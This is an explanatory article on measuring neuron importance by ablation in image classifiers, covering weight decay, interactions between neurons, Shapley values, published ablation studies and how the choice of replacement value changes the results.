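# Measuring neuron importance by ablation in image classifiers, and how weight decay changes the result

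## Neurons, ablation and weight decay: the basics

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns a label, such as "cat" or "truck". Most modern classifiers are neural networks, which are long chains of simple arithmetic whose numerical settings are learned from labelled examples. A network contains from dozens to many thousands of computing elements called neurons, and ordinary training does not force it to depend on all of them equally.

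Ablation is a way to find out which neurons a trained network depends on. A researcher disables a neuron, or a group of neurons, and measures how many more pictures the network gets wrong. It is harder to find out why a neuron matters. The task may require it, for example if no network could tell a 4 from a 9 without detecting a particular stroke. Or the dependence may come from the way this network was trained, and another network with the same layout and images but a different training rule would spread the work over several neurons. Researchers can try to separate these explanations by varying weight decay, a common addition to training that keeps the network's weights (its numerical settings) small, while leaving the task unchanged. Researchers have studied ablation in general much more than how weight decay changes its results.

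### Neurons and layers

A neuron takes in a list of numbers, multiplies each one by a weight, adds up the products and one more number, the bias, and passes the sum through an activation function. The output is the neuron's activation. The textbook Dive into Deep Learning names the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, as the most popular activation function. Its formula is max(x, 0), so it leaves a positive sum unchanged and turns a negative one into zero.

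Suppose a neuron takes the brightness of two pixels as input, with weights 2 and −1 and a bias of 0.1. If the brightnesses are 0.5 and 0.8, the sum is 1.0 − 0.8 + 0.1 = 0.3, and the activation is 0.3. If they are 0.2 and 0.9, the sum is 0.4 − 0.9 + 0.1 = −0.4, and the activation is 0.

A layer is a set of neurons that work side by side on the same input. In a fully connected layer, every neuron receives all the activations of the layer before. With x for the list of inputs, W for the table of weights and b for the biases, the whole layer computes

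h = ReLU(Wx + b)

and passes h on to the next layer. The ReLU is what makes it worthwhile to stack layers at all. Without it, the weights of two successive layers would multiply out into a single table of weights, and the deeper network could compute nothing that a one-layer network could not.

Meyes, Lu and colleagues (2019), in *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks*, worked with a small network that classifies handwritten digits. Its 784 inputs are the pixels of a 28-by-28 image. They feed a hidden layer (one between input and output) of 20 neurons, which feeds a second hidden layer of 10, which feeds 10 output neurons, one for each digit. The softmax function then turns the ten outputs into probabilities, and the digit with the highest probability is the network's answer. The network has no biases, so training changes only its 784 × 20 + 20 × 10 + 10 × 10 = 15,980 weights.

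Larger image classifiers mostly use convolutional layers. A neuron in such a layer has a small patch of weights, called a filter, often 3 pixels by 3, and applies it at every position in the image. This produces a grid of activations, called a channel or feature map, which records how strongly the filter's pattern appears at each position. On a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels, a 3-by-3 filter has 27 weights (nine each for red, green and blue) and produces up to 1,024 activations. Since all of these activations come from the same weights, researchers usually count the channel as one element. *On the Importance of Single Directions for Generalization* (Morcos, Barrett and colleagues, 2018) uses the word "unit" for both a single node in a fully connected layer and an entire feature map. The word "neuron" is also used in both senses.

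### Training and test accuracy

The weights start out random. Training then changes them so as to lower the loss, a number that is high when the network assigns little probability to the correct labels. The standard method is gradient descent. For each weight, the training program works out how the loss would change if that weight rose slightly; the list of these slopes is the gradient. It then moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss:

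w ← w − α∇f(w)

Here w stands for the weights, f for the loss, ∇f for its gradient, and α for the learning rate, which sets the size of the step. If the learning rate is too high, the steps overshoot, and if it is too low, training is very slow. Computing the gradient over every training image at every step would take too long, so the program estimates it from a new small batch of images, called a mini-batch, at each step. This method is called stochastic gradient descent (SGD). Ioffe and Szegedy (2015), in *Batch Normalization*, point out that the estimate improves as the batch grows, and that parallel hardware processes a batch much faster than the same images one at a time.

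A network with enough weights can fit its training images by memorising their accidental details and then do badly on new images, which is called overfitting. Researchers therefore keep some images out of training and report test accuracy, the percentage of those images that the trained network labels correctly. With ten equally common classes, random guessing would score about 10%. Regularisation is any change to training meant to improve performance on unseen data.

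Ablation experiments on image classifiers draw on a few public datasets:

- MNIST, which LeCun, Cortes and Burges describe in *The MNIST Database*, has 60,000 training and 10,000 test images of handwritten digits.
- Fashion-MNIST, by Xiao, Rasul and Vollgraf (2017), copies MNIST's format and size but shows ten kinds of clothing, shoes and bags, which are harder to tell apart.
- CIFAR-10, which Krizhevsky created with two colleagues, has 50,000 training and 10,000 test images in colour, 32 pixels square, in ten classes such as frog and truck.
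- ImageNet, in the version for the ImageNet (2012) competition, has 1.2 million training photographs in 1,000 categories, and 50,000 labelled validation images that usually serve as the test set.

For ImageNet many papers give top-5 accuracy, which counts an answer as correct if the right label is among the network's five best guesses.

### Ablation and the lesion analogy

Ablating a neuron means replacing its activation with a value that does not depend on the current image. The simplest value is zero, but other choices can change the result. The researcher measures the intact network's test accuracy, clamps the neuron to the replacement value, measures accuracy again on the same images, and compares the two. The researcher does not retrain the network in between, so all other neurons keep their weights. To ablate a convolutional channel, the researcher clamps every position in its grid.

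Suppose the two-pixel neuron above feeds the "cat" output with a weight of 1.5. On the image where its activation is 0.3, it adds 0.45 to the cat score. Clamping the activation to zero removes that 0.45, so if "cat" led "dog" by less than that, the predicted label changes to "dog". On the image where the activation was already 0, clamping changes nothing. The fall in test accuracy is the net effect over thousands of images, and ablation may correct a few that the intact network got wrong.

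The logic of ablation comes from neuroscience. In the nineteenth century the French physiologist Pierre Flourens removed parts of animals' nervous systems and observed which abilities disappeared. *Causal Abstraction* (2023), a theoretical treatment of interventions on neural networks, explains that if damage to a brain region impairs a behaviour in such lesion studies, the experimenter assumes that the region helped produce that behaviour. *Detection Transformers Under the Knife* (Hütten, Hölken and colleagues, 2025) traces the use of the word "ablation" for technical systems to the AI researcher Allen Newell. Newell argued that even the designers of a complex system do not always know what each part contributes, so it makes sense to remove parts and observe what changes.

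Ablation suits artificial networks better than brains. Morcos and Barrett (2018), in *Understanding deep learning through neuron deletion*, note that neuroscientists cannot remove exactly one chosen neuron, which takes a line or two of code in an artificial network. Surgical lesions are also permanent, and cooling the cortex, though reversible, silences a whole patch at once. In an artificial network, the researcher can restore the neuron exactly, ablate its neighbour, and test again on identical images as often as the computing budget allows.

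Ablation shares the weaknesses of lesion studies. If ablating a neuron harms performance, the current network needed that neuron, but the result doesn't show what the neuron was computing. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) stresses that single neurons often carry information about several concepts and that one concept may be spread over many neurons, so a lesion seldom isolates a single function. A neuron may also have been in use even if ablating it does no harm, because other neurons may have been able to compensate for its loss.

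Ablation in this sense is easy to confuse with two related practices. Many machine-learning papers include an "ablation study", which tests a design feature by training the network again without it to show that the feature helps. Retraining gives the network a chance to adapt to the feature's absence. Pruning does remove neurons or weights from a trained network, but its purpose is to make the network smaller and faster. Hütten and colleagues observe that the set-ups can look much alike even though the aims differ.

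A more familiar way to study neurons is to run many images through the network and note which ones produce high activations. This kind of work made "cat neurons" well known, which Morcos and Barrett describe as hidden neurons that are active only for images of cats. Observing activations shows what a neuron responds to, but doesn't show whether the network uses the response. A neuron could be active for every cat and nothing else, yet have outgoing weights so close to zero that it barely affects the cat score. Ablation would reveal how small that effect is. It would also identify a neuron that has no recognisable preference but on which many correct answers depend.

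### Weight decay and the L2 penalty

Weight decay shrinks every weight by a small fraction at each training step. Loshchilov and Hutter (2017), in *Decoupled Weight Decay Regularization*, take its definition from work by Hanson and Pratt in 1988:

w ← (1 − λ)w − α∇f(w)

The only new symbol is λ, the rate of decay per step; with λ = 0 the rule is ordinary gradient descent. At each step, decay pulls a weight towards zero while the gradient moves it in the direction that lowers the loss. A weight that keeps lowering the loss on the training images settles where the two effects balance. If the gradient is zero, the weight only shrinks. With λ = 0.00005, it would keep about 61% of its size after 10,000 steps and less than 1% after 100,000. This begins to explain how weight decay can leave an entire neuron inactive.

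The L2 penalty leaves the update rule alone and changes the loss instead:

f(w) + (λ′/2)‖w‖²

The term ‖w‖² is the sum of the squares of all the weights, and λ′ sets how heavily it counts. Dive into Deep Learning's *Weight Decay* explains its purpose with a model that multiplies the readings of two side-by-side thermometers by two weights and adds the results. The weights (1, 1) and (501, −499) both sum to 2, so they give the same prediction whenever the thermometers agree. If the first thermometer reads a tenth of a degree too high, the prediction moves by 0.1 with the first pair of weights and by 50.1 with the second. The large weights may fit a small training set slightly better by chance, but their squares sum to 500,002, compared with 2 for the small weights, so even a tiny penalty rules them out.

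For plain gradient descent, weight decay and the L2 penalty are the same thing. The gradient of the penalty term is λ′w, so a step on the penalised loss gives

w ← w − α(∇f(w) + λ′w) = (1 − αλ′)w − α∇f(w)

This is the weight-decay rule with λ = αλ′. For instance, a learning rate of 0.1 and a penalty coefficient of 0.0005 produce the decay rate of 0.00005 used above. The right size of penalty therefore depends on the learning rate, which Loshchilov and Hutter say people often overlook. If α is halved, the same λ′ shrinks the weights only half as much per step.

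The equivalence breaks down for adaptive optimisers, which give each weight its own step size. Adam, the best-known of these, keeps a running record of how large each weight's gradients have been and divides that weight's step by their typical size. Under an L2 penalty, the pull towards zero is part of the gradient, so Adam divides it too. If two weights are equal in size but one usually has gradients a hundred times larger, the penalty shrinks the weight with larger gradients roughly a hundred times less. True weight decay bypasses the division and shrinks both by the same fraction. Loshchilov and Hutter prove that when an optimiser rescales gradients unequally across weights, no choice of λ′ makes the L2 penalty reproduce weight decay, and they propose a variant, AdamW, that applies the decay as a separate step. The two methods differ even under momentum, a milder modification in which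 SGD steps along a running average of recent gradients, as *Correction of Decoupled Weight Decay* (2025) notes. The average includes the L2 pull but not the decay.

Because an L2 penalty and weight decay coincide in the simplest case, popular software libraries have often labeled an L2 penalty "weight decay". If a paper reports training with Adam and weight decay, the method may be either one, and the difference affects which weights shrink.

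### Dropout and batch normalisation

Dropout (Srivastava, Hinton and colleagues, *Dropout*, 2014) is a regulariser that sets randomly chosen activations to zero during training, with a new random choice for each training example. After training, the whole network runs, with its weights scaled down to compensate for the extra active neurons. Dropout affects a neuron much as ablation does, but it happens during training, so the weights can adapt to it.

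Batch normalisation rescales each neuron's summed input, before the activation function, to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 across the current mini-batch. It then multiplies the result by a learned scale and adds a learned shift. Each neuron has its own scale and shift, except in a convolutional layer, where all the neurons in a channel share them. After training, fixed averages replace the mini-batch mean and variance, so the output for an image no longer depends on the other images in its batch. Ioffe and Szegedy designed batch normalisation to speed up training and found that it also acts as a regulariser.

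## Importance as a drop in accuracy, for one neuron and for a group

The accuracy drop measures the importance of a group of neurons in the same way as that of a single one. For a group S,

I(S) = Acc(intact) − Acc(S ablated)

If a network labels 92% of the test images correctly, and 89% after the researcher ablates S, then I(S) is 3 percentage points. A negative value means the network is more accurate without the group. Guessing among ten classes still scores about 10%, so in practice a network that starts at 92% can lose at most about 82 points.

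If importance added up, a researcher could ablate each neuron once and find the importance of any group by addition. The interaction of two groups A and B measures how far this fails:

J(A, B) = I(A and B together) − I(A) − I(B)

A positive J means that losing A does more harm once B is gone, and a negative J means that it does less. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) measures the effect of all 4,096 subsets of 12 chosen neurons in a network that answers written questions, then applies the same formula to pairs of neurons. Each additional neuron doubles the number of subsets, so measuring them all is possible only for very small groups.

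### Redundancy and synergy in two small examples

Suppose a task has two equally common labels, 0 and 1, and the network's answer depends on two neurons, P and Q, whose activations are also 0 or 1. Ablation sets an activation to 0.

Suppose first that P and Q are duplicates, both equal to the correct label, and that the network answers 1 if at least one of them is active. The network is still right on every image if either one is removed, because the other suffices. If both are removed, it always answers 0 and is right half the time.

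Now suppose the label is the exclusive-or of the two neurons, so it is 1 if exactly one of them is active and 0 otherwise. All four combinations of activations are equally common, and the network computes the exclusive-or correctly. With P clamped to 0, the network's answer equals Q's activation, which matches the label only on the half of the images where P would have been 0 anyway. Ablating Q instead also reduces accuracy to 50%. Ablating both makes the network always answer 0, which is again correct on half of the images.

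| Drop in accuracy, in points | Duplicate neurons | Exclusive-or neurons |
|---|---|---|
| P ablated | 0 | 50 |
| Q ablated | 0 | 50 |
| P and Q ablated | 50 | 50 |
| Sum of the two single drops | 0 | 100 |
| Interaction J(P, Q) | +50 | −50 |

Ablating the neurons together lowers accuracy by the same amount in both columns. But the single-neuron drops add up to zero for the duplicates and to twice the joint drop for the exclusive-or pair. A researcher who ablated one neuron at a time would conclude that the duplicates are useless.

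*Shannon observables* (Gutknecht, Rosas and colleagues, 2025) divides the information two neurons carry about a label into redundant information, which either neuron provides alone, unique information, which only one of them provides, and synergistic information, which is available only from both together. A label with two equally likely values contains one bit of information. Each duplicate neuron carries the whole bit, so all of it is redundant. Knowing either exclusive-or neuron alone leaves the label as uncertain as before, so in that case the whole bit is synergistic.

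With three or more neurons, redundancy and synergy are no longer simple opposites. Gutknecht and colleagues give the example of information that any two of three neurons provide but no single neuron does. This information is synergistic because it takes two neurons to provide it, but it is also redundant in that if any one neuron is removed, the other two still provide it.

The sign of J is not a reliable guide to redundancy or synergy, because accuracy is too coarse a measure. Suppose that "cat" leads "dog" by 1.0 on some image, and that one neuron adds 0.6 to the cat score because of the fur and another adds 0.6 because of the ears. Ablating either leaves a lead of 0.4, but ablating both puts "dog" ahead by 0.2. The interaction is positive although the neurons detect different things. A negative interaction can be just as misleading, because if ablating either of two unrelated groups already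 reduces the network to guessing, ablating both can hardly lower accuracy further.

### The Shapley value

Neither single drops nor joint drops assign each neuron a fair share of the accuracy, so some researchers use the Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley devised in the 1950s to divide a team's winnings among its players. All neurons start ablated and are restored one at a time. A neuron's Shapley value is the accuracy gained when it is restored, averaged over all possible orders.

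For the duplicates, whichever neuron returns first raises accuracy from 50% to 100%, and the other adds nothing. For the exclusive-or pair, the neuron that returns first adds nothing and the other adds 50 points. Averaged over the two orders, P and Q get 25 points each in both examples. These values sum to 50 points, the gap in accuracy between the intact network and the network without either neuron.

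The general formula, for n neurons that form the set N, is

φᵢ = (1/n) Σ [V(S ∪ {i}) − V(S)] / C(n − 1, |S|)

where the sum runs over every set S of neurons that excludes neuron i, V(S) is the accuracy with only the neurons in S working, and C(n − 1, |S|) is the number of such sets of the same size as S. Ghorbani and Zou (2020), in *Neuron Shapley*, point out that this is the only way of dividing the total that satisfies three conditions. A neuron that never changes the score gets zero, interchangeable neurons get equal values, and values for a sum of two scores are the sums of the values for each. Because of the last condition, a neuron's value for overall accuracy is simply the average of its values for the separate classes, if all classes are equally common.

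The drawback is that Shapley values don't distinguish redundancy from synergy. In the examples, each neuron gets a value of 25 in both cases. In *Who Does What in Deep Learning?*, Dixit, Fakhar and colleagues (2025) compute Shapley values for neurons in digit classifiers. They acknowledge that individual values cannot show whether two neurons overlap, and leave the analysis of pairs to future work.

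Exact Shapley values are out of reach for a real classifier. Inception-v3, the convolutional network that Ghorbani and Zou studied on ImageNet, has 17,216 filters before its output layer, and the number of subsets is 2 to the power of 17,216. Their method, Neuron Shapley, estimates the values in three steps:

1. It draws random orders of the filters and removes the filters one by one, recording how accuracy changes at each removal. The average over many orders approaches the exact value.
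2. It abandons an order once accuracy has fallen below a threshold, and counts the remaining filters' contributions in that order as zero.
3. It keeps a margin of error for each filter's value and, after each round, continues to sample only those filters that might still fall on either side of the boundary of the top 100.

Ghorbani and Zou remove a filter by fixing its output at its mean over a set of images, though they call this "zeroing out". They estimate accuracy at each step from a random batch of 128 images.

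The values are very uneven. Removing the 10 filters with the highest values cut test accuracy from 74% to 38%, and removing the top 20 cut it to 8%. With the top 30 removed, the network did no better than chance. Removing 20 random filters did not change accuracy. However, the random filters came from the whole network, while the top 100 were disproportionately in early layers, so part of the difference may be due to the layer rather than the particular filters.

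Ghorbani and Zou also ranked filters by how much accuracy dropped when each one was removed alone. In tests on four ImageNet classes, removing the filters with the highest Shapley values for a class lowered accuracy on that class more than removing the top filters in this simpler ranking. The tests used only 25 images per class, so each image accounted for 4 percentage points of a class's accuracy.

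In a network this large, Shapley values also give duplicates less credit than the two-neuron example suggests. Removing about 10% of Inception-v3's filters at random ruins the network, so a filter earns credit mainly in the orders that remove it within the first tenth. A filter without a substitute falls within the first tenth in about 10% of orders. If two filters are duplicates, the damage appears only when both fall within the first tenth, which happens in about 1% of orders, and the two share the credit. Each would therefore get roughly a twentieth of the value of a filter that did the same job alone. A high Shapley value in such a network thus indicates that a filter is hard to replace.

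The whole calculation took 21 hours on a cluster of 100 machines with 12 processor cores each. On SqueezeNet, a smaller network, restricting the sampling to filters near the boundary cut the number of samples to 8.7% of what plain random sampling needed. The amount of computation is still the main obstacle. Dixit and colleagues needed almost nine days on one graphics processor to sample 1,000 orders of the 256 components of a large language model, and *Shapley Neuron Values for Continual Learning* (2026) adopts Ghorbani and Zou's sampling scheme because exact values still take too much computation.

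### Pairs of neurons in a digit classifier

In a very small network, researchers can ablate pairs of neurons directly. Meyes and colleagues did this in their MNIST network, which reached 94.6% test accuracy after 100 passes through the training images. They ablated a neuron by setting all its incoming weights to zero. In a network without biases, this fixes the neuron's activation at zero.

Single neurons in the first hidden layer differed enormously in importance:

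| Neuron ablated | Overall drop, in points | Effect on particular digits |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 44.5 | Accuracy on 1, 4, 7 and 9 falls by more than 80 points each |
| 3 | 25.4 | Accuracy on 5 rises by 5.7 points |
| 20 | 14.6 | Mainly harms 1, 6 and 9 |
| 19 | 11.6 | Mainly harms 1 |
| 6 | 1.4 | Little effect |

Neurons 11, 13 and 18 mattered about as little as neuron 6.

Meyes and colleagues then ablated pairs of neurons from the same layer, looking for pairs that reduced accuracy by more than the sum of their single drops. They found several, and the effect was strongest for neurons 4 and 16. More than half of the sixes were classified correctly after the loss of either neuron 12 or neuron 19, but misclassified after the loss of both. They interpret this as redundancy, in which each neuron represents features of a six well enough to compensate for the loss of the other. Ablating a pair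 could also improve accuracy by more than the sum of the separate gains. Ablating neurons 5 and 10 together raised accuracy on the digit 5 by 5.16 points, although the separate gains were 3.14 and 0.45.

The table also implies interactions in the opposite direction within the same layer of 20 neurons. The individual drops for neurons 12, 3, 20 and 19 sum to 96.1 points, more than the network's entire accuracy, so ablating all four together must reduce accuracy by less than that sum.

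Both effects can occur in the same pair and cancel out. An image that is misclassified only after the double ablation counts +1 towards the interaction. An image that is misclassified after each single ablation and after the double ablation counts −1, because the two single drops include it twice. If a pair has a hundred images of each kind, J is zero although the two neurons affect each other's importance on all two hundred. The image-by-image counts that Meyes and colleagues report for the sixes are therefore more informative than the overall figure. However, the counts come from one trained network, and the fur-and-ears objection applies to interpreting them as redundancy, because two neurons may contribute different evidence, either piece of which is enough for a correct classification.

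### Cumulative ablation and memorisation

To measure the effect of larger losses, a researcher can ablate neurons in a fixed order, without restoring any, and plot accuracy against the number removed. If importance were additive, the average of these curves over all possible orders would be a straight line from intact accuracy down to chance. A flat stretch followed by a steep fall indicates that the network can lose some neurons with little effect, but not many together. The curves also relate to Shapley values, because a neuron's Shapley value is the drop in accuracy when it is removed, averaged over all orders.

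Morcos and colleagues used cumulative ablation to compare networks that had learned a general rule with networks that had memorised their training images. To force memorisation, they shuffled some or all of the training labels, so a picture of a frog might be labelled "truck". Shuffling kept the proportions of the labels the same but removed their connection with the pictures, so a network could fit the shuffled labels only by memorising individual images. They trained a fully connected network on MNIST, an 11-layer convolutional network on CIFAR-10 and a 50-layer convolutional network on ImageNet, varying the fraction of shuffled labels for each.

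They then set activations to zero in 10 random orders, using all hidden neurons in the MNIST network and the channels of the last three layers in the other two. They measured accuracy on the training images, because no network can predict shuffled labels for new images. All the curves began near 100% and ended at chance. In between, networks trained on shuffled labels lost accuracy sooner than networks trained on true labels, although a larger fraction of shuffled labels did not always mean an earlier loss.

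Shuffled labels are an extreme case, so Morcos and colleagues also trained 200 networks with the same layout on the true CIFAR-10 labels, varying the random starting weights, the order of the images and the learning rate. The five networks that did best on new images withstood ablation better than the five that did worst. In a further set of 192 networks, test accuracy had a rank correlation of 0.91 (1 would mean identical rankings) with the area under the ablation curve, which is larger when accuracy falls more slowly as more neurons are ablated.

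They concluded that networks that memorise depend more on "single directions", meaning individual neurons or weighted combinations of neurons. Their explanation is that memorising thousands of unrelated facts uses more of the network's capacity than learning a rule does, so a randomly chosen neuron is more likely to hold something the network needs.

The comparison with shuffled labels supports this well, because it changes the labels and leaves the layout alone. The other evidence has two limitations. Adding random noise to all neurons at once also hurt the memorising networks more, so they may be fragile in general rather than only dependent on particular neurons. Among networks trained on true labels, the learning rate was deliberately varied and could have influenced both test accuracy and robustness. The set of 192 networks varied learning rate and batch size, so it provides no evidence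 about weight decay. Morcos and colleagues did test dropout and batch normalisation, which affected the curves differently.

### Overall accuracy, class accuracy, loss and rank

Overall accuracy, the main measure of damage so far, can miss severe damage to a single class. *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2018) gives an example from AlexNet, an early convolutional network, trained to recognise 365 kinds of scene. One channel in its fifth convolutional layer responds to beds. Ablating that channel lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23 points on "youth hostel" and by 15 on "bedroom".

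When all classes have the same number of test images, the drop in overall accuracy is the average of the drops in each class, so a loss of 23 points in one of 365 classes lowers overall accuracy by only 0.06 points. The two bedroom-like classes together account for about half of the overall drop.

Such specialisation was common in this network. In the three convolutional layers that Zhou and colleagues plotted, removing any single channel lowered overall accuracy by less than 1 point. But in the fifth convolutional layer, more than half of the channels each lowered accuracy on at least one class by more than 10 points when removed, and the largest drop for a class was 50 points. Picking the worst of 365 classes exaggerates the effect somewhat, because accuracy on some classes will fall by chance. Zhou and colleagues therefore repeated the measurement with random combinations of channels instead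 of single channels. The worst class drops were smaller, so chance does not explain the whole effect.

They also built a group for each class by repeatedly ablating whichever channel lowered accuracy on that class most. Ablating five channels lowered the class's accuracy by about 28 points on average, and ablating ten lowered it by more than 40, while ablating random sets of the same size had almost no effect. This greedy search takes much less computation than testing every group, but it can miss channels that are exact duplicates, because removing only one of them doesn't lower accuracy.

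Morcos and colleagues found that a neuron's class selectivity is a poor guide to its overall importance. Zhou and colleagues confirmed this for overall accuracy, but not for the class whose accuracy dropped most when the neuron was removed.

Accuracy per class still measures only whether answers are right, while the loss also detects damage too small to change any answer. Suppose the scores for three classes are 3, 2 and 1, with the correct class first. The softmax function gives the correct class a probability of 67%. If ablation halves all three scores, that probability falls to 51%. This lower confidence raises the loss from 0.41 to 0.68, but the prediction stays the same because the correct class still has the highest score.

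The rank of the correct class separates these two effects. It is 0 if the correct class has the highest score, 1 if one class scores higher, and so on. Rescaling all the scores leaves it unchanged. Accuracy counts one error whether the correct class falls from first place to second or to 400th, but the rank records the difference. Kousar and Zia (2026), in *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision*, use the logarithm of one plus the rank, so that a fall from first to second place weighs more than a fall from 400th to 401st.

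The choice of score can change a conclusion, as Kousar and Zia's results show for MambaVision, an image classifier built from large blocks, each with many neurons. They compared removing a block with applying a disturbance of the same size whose values they had shuffled among the block's channels. A few blocks had small effects on the probability of the correct class that the shuffled disturbance did not reproduce. But removal and the shuffled disturbance were almost equally harmful when scored by rank, so Kousar and Zia attribute those small effects to changes in confidence.

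### Interactions in recent models

Work from 2025 and 2026 confirms that the accuracy drops from removing components one at a time poorly predict the drop from removing them together, though much of it concerns components larger than neurons. Kousar and Zia found that removing one block from MambaVision lowered ImageNet accuracy by 0.11 to 0.34 points on average, depending on model size. Removing all the blocks of one type lowered accuracy by 3.7 to 8.4 times the sum of their separate drops.

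A large disturbance might do disproportionate damage whatever it contains, so they also applied shuffled disturbances to the same groups of blocks. The damage from these compounded much less, which suggests that the blocks compensate for one another. For pairs of neighbouring blocks, however, shuffling both disturbances in the same way, so that they still reinforced each other, reproduced most of the excess damage. Meyes and colleagues had no such control for their pairs of neurons, so some of the excess they found may have the same explanation.

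Safaai, Landau and colleagues (2026), in *Task Relevance Is Not Local Replaceability*, tested whether other channels in a layer could replace a missing one. They removed 2,720 channels, one at a time, from convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-100, a dataset with 100 classes, and substituted a reconstruction of each channel from eight others in the same layer. Among removals that had noticeably raised the loss, the reconstruction lowered it in 84% of cases and reversed a median of 69% of the increase.

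So the layer often still contained most of what the network needed, but the later layers, with their weights fixed, could not use it. Gutknecht and colleagues make the same point about their digit classifiers, which had three hidden layers of five neurons each. Ablating a neuron tended to reduce accuracy more when the neuron held more information about the digit that its neighbours lacked (rank correlation 0.72). But ablating a neuron with no such information can still reduce accuracy if the trained weights rely on that neuron and ignore the equivalent information elsewhere, so a large drop from ablating one neuron does not rule out redundancy.

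Studies of models that process language, alone or with images, show the same mixture of interactions:

- *Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (2026) examines models that answer questions about pictures, and ablates attention heads, components that move information between parts of the input. In Qwen-VL 7B, ablating a group of 21 heads changed many answers, and for 85.5% of these no single head could do the same. In PaliGemma 3B the figure was 35.3%, and one head accounted for 60% of the group's effect.
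- *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) measures how far GPT-2 small, a language model, prefers the right name in a sentence to a wrong one. Removing eleven related heads together reduced this margin by 1.30, compared with 0.67 for the sum of the single effects. A random set of the same size was roughly additive.
- *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (2026) finds interactions of both signs among the early layers of the same model.

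The GPT-2 experiment also shows that testing only a small group can miss redundancy. Three of the eleven heads are the main ones, and the others are backups. Removing only the three main heads reduced the margin by 0.28, close to 0.30, the sum of their individual effects. These three showed no sign of redundancy because the backups that compensated for their loss were outside the group.

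## How a neuron is removed: comparing ablation methods

The value that replaces an ablated neuron's activation can determine whether the neuron looks vital or useless. Researchers mainly use five replacements. In the formulas below, h(x) is the neuron's activation on image x, p(x) is the list of class probabilities from the intact network, and p(x; a) is the same list when the neuron's activation is fixed at a.

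| Method | Replacement for h(x) |
|---|---|
| Zero ablation | 0 |
| Mean ablation | μ = E[h(x)], the average activation over a set of images |
| Resample ablation | h(x′), where x′ is another image drawn at random |
| Peak ablation | yₖ + ε/2, the middle of the fullest bin when activations are sorted into bins of width ε starting at y₁, y₂, … |
| Optimal ablation | a* = the value of a that minimises E[L(p(x; a), p(x))] |

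E is an average over images, and L is a loss that grows as the two lists of probabilities differ more. *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads* (Pochinkov, Pasero and Shibayama, 2024) introduced peak ablation, and *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) introduced optimal ablation.

Suppose a neuron outputs 0 on nine images out of ten and 10 on the tenth. Mean ablation sets it to 1, a value it never takes. Peak ablation sets it very close to 0. Resample ablation draws a new value for each image, usually 0 and occasionally 10. The optimal value depends on the rest of the network and has no formula, so Li and Janson start from the mean and adjust the constant by gradient descent, keeping all the weights fixed.

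### Constant replacement as a change of biases

Four of the five methods use a constant, and clamping a neuron to a constant has the same effect as deleting it and adjusting the biases of the next layer, as Amjad, Liu and Geiger (2018) note in *Understanding Individual Neuron Importance Using Information Theory*. Before its activation function, neuron k in the next layer computes the sum

zₖ = bₖ + Σₚ wₚₖhₚ

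where bₖ is its bias and wₚₖ is the weight from neuron p. If neuron j outputs the constant a, its term no longer varies and can join the bias:

zₖ = (bₖ + wⱼₖa) + Σₚ≠ⱼ wₚₖhₚ

Fixing neuron j's activation at a constant a is equivalent to removing the neuron and adding wⱼₖa to the bias bₖ of each neuron k that receives its output. Zero ablation leaves these biases unchanged, while mean ablation adds neuron j's average contribution to each. Zero, mean, peak and optimal ablation therefore differ only in the biases of the resulting network.

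Clamping a whole convolutional channel to one value is equivalent to removing the channel and adjusting the next layer's biases, except near the image border, where filters usually overlap a margin of zeros. Resample ablation amounts to adding a random bias that changes with every image.

### A neuron that always outputs about 5

The biases can matter more than the neuron. Suppose a neuron outputs 4.9, 5.0 or 5.1, each on a third of the images. It feeds a unit in the next layer that also receives a second input, u, which varies between 0 and 2 and carries useful evidence about the image. The unit computes

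ReLU(h + u − 5)

Training has set the bias to −5, which cancels the neuron's usual output. If h is 5.1 and u is 1.2, the unit outputs 1.3.

Under zero ablation the unit computes ReLU(u − 5). Since u never exceeds 2, the unit outputs 0 on every image and no longer passes on the evidence in u. Under mean ablation the unit computes ReLU(5 + u − 5), which is u, so its output never differs from its original value by more than 0.1. A researcher would therefore call the neuron essential after zero ablation but dispensable after mean ablation. The neuron's activation carries almost no information about the image, and although the network needs the constant 5 that it provides, a bias could provide it just as well.

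Large networks contain extreme cases of this. In *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) found that a few activations, the numbers passed between layers, are very large and nearly constant. In the language model LLaMA2-7B, the largest averages about 2,557, with a standard deviation of 141, while a typical activation has a magnitude of about 0.2. Setting these few activations to zero in one early layer cut average accuracy on five question-answering tests from 68.95% to 36.75%, while setting them to their means left it at 68.94%. Zeroing the same number of ordinary activations did not lower accuracy.

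Sun and colleagues saw the same pattern in CLIP, a model that classifies pictures by matching them with written descriptions. Zeroing its two largest activations lowered ImageNet accuracy significantly, but fixing them at their means made a negligible difference. They also studied image models with four "registers", extra slots that hold no part of the picture. Fixing every register activation in every layer at its mean changed ImageNet accuracy by at most 0.2 points across four model sizes.

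### Lost information and unfamiliar inputs

An accuracy drop therefore combines two effects. The later layers lose the information about the image that the neuron's activation carried, and they receive an input that may push them toward a wrong answer. Li and Janson call these effects deletion and spoofing. Spoofing has two forms. The replacement may be a normal activation for a different image, so the network treats a cat as it would treat a truck. Or the replacement and the other activations may form a combination that never occurred in training, so the later layers have not learned to handle it. In the example above, mean ablation deletes the little information that the neuron carried, and nearly all the damage from zero ablation comes from spoofing.

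The average squared size of the disturbance shows part of the difference between methods. With σ² for the variance of the neuron's activation, it is

- σ² + (μ − a)² for a constant a, which gives σ² + μ² for zero ablation and σ² for mean ablation;
- 2σ² for resample ablation, because the original activation and its replacement both vary.

*Thinking Sparks!* (2025), a study of language models trained to reason, uses the same split to explain why zero and mean ablation measure different kinds of importance. Zero ablation removes both a component's average output and its variation around that average, while mean ablation removes only the variation. The two neurons used as examples so far give very different figures:

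| Average squared disturbance | Zero | Mean | Resample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron that outputs 4.9, 5.0 or 5.1 | 25.007 | 0.007 | 0.013 |
| Neuron that outputs 0 on 90% of images and 10 on the rest | 10 | 9 | 18 |

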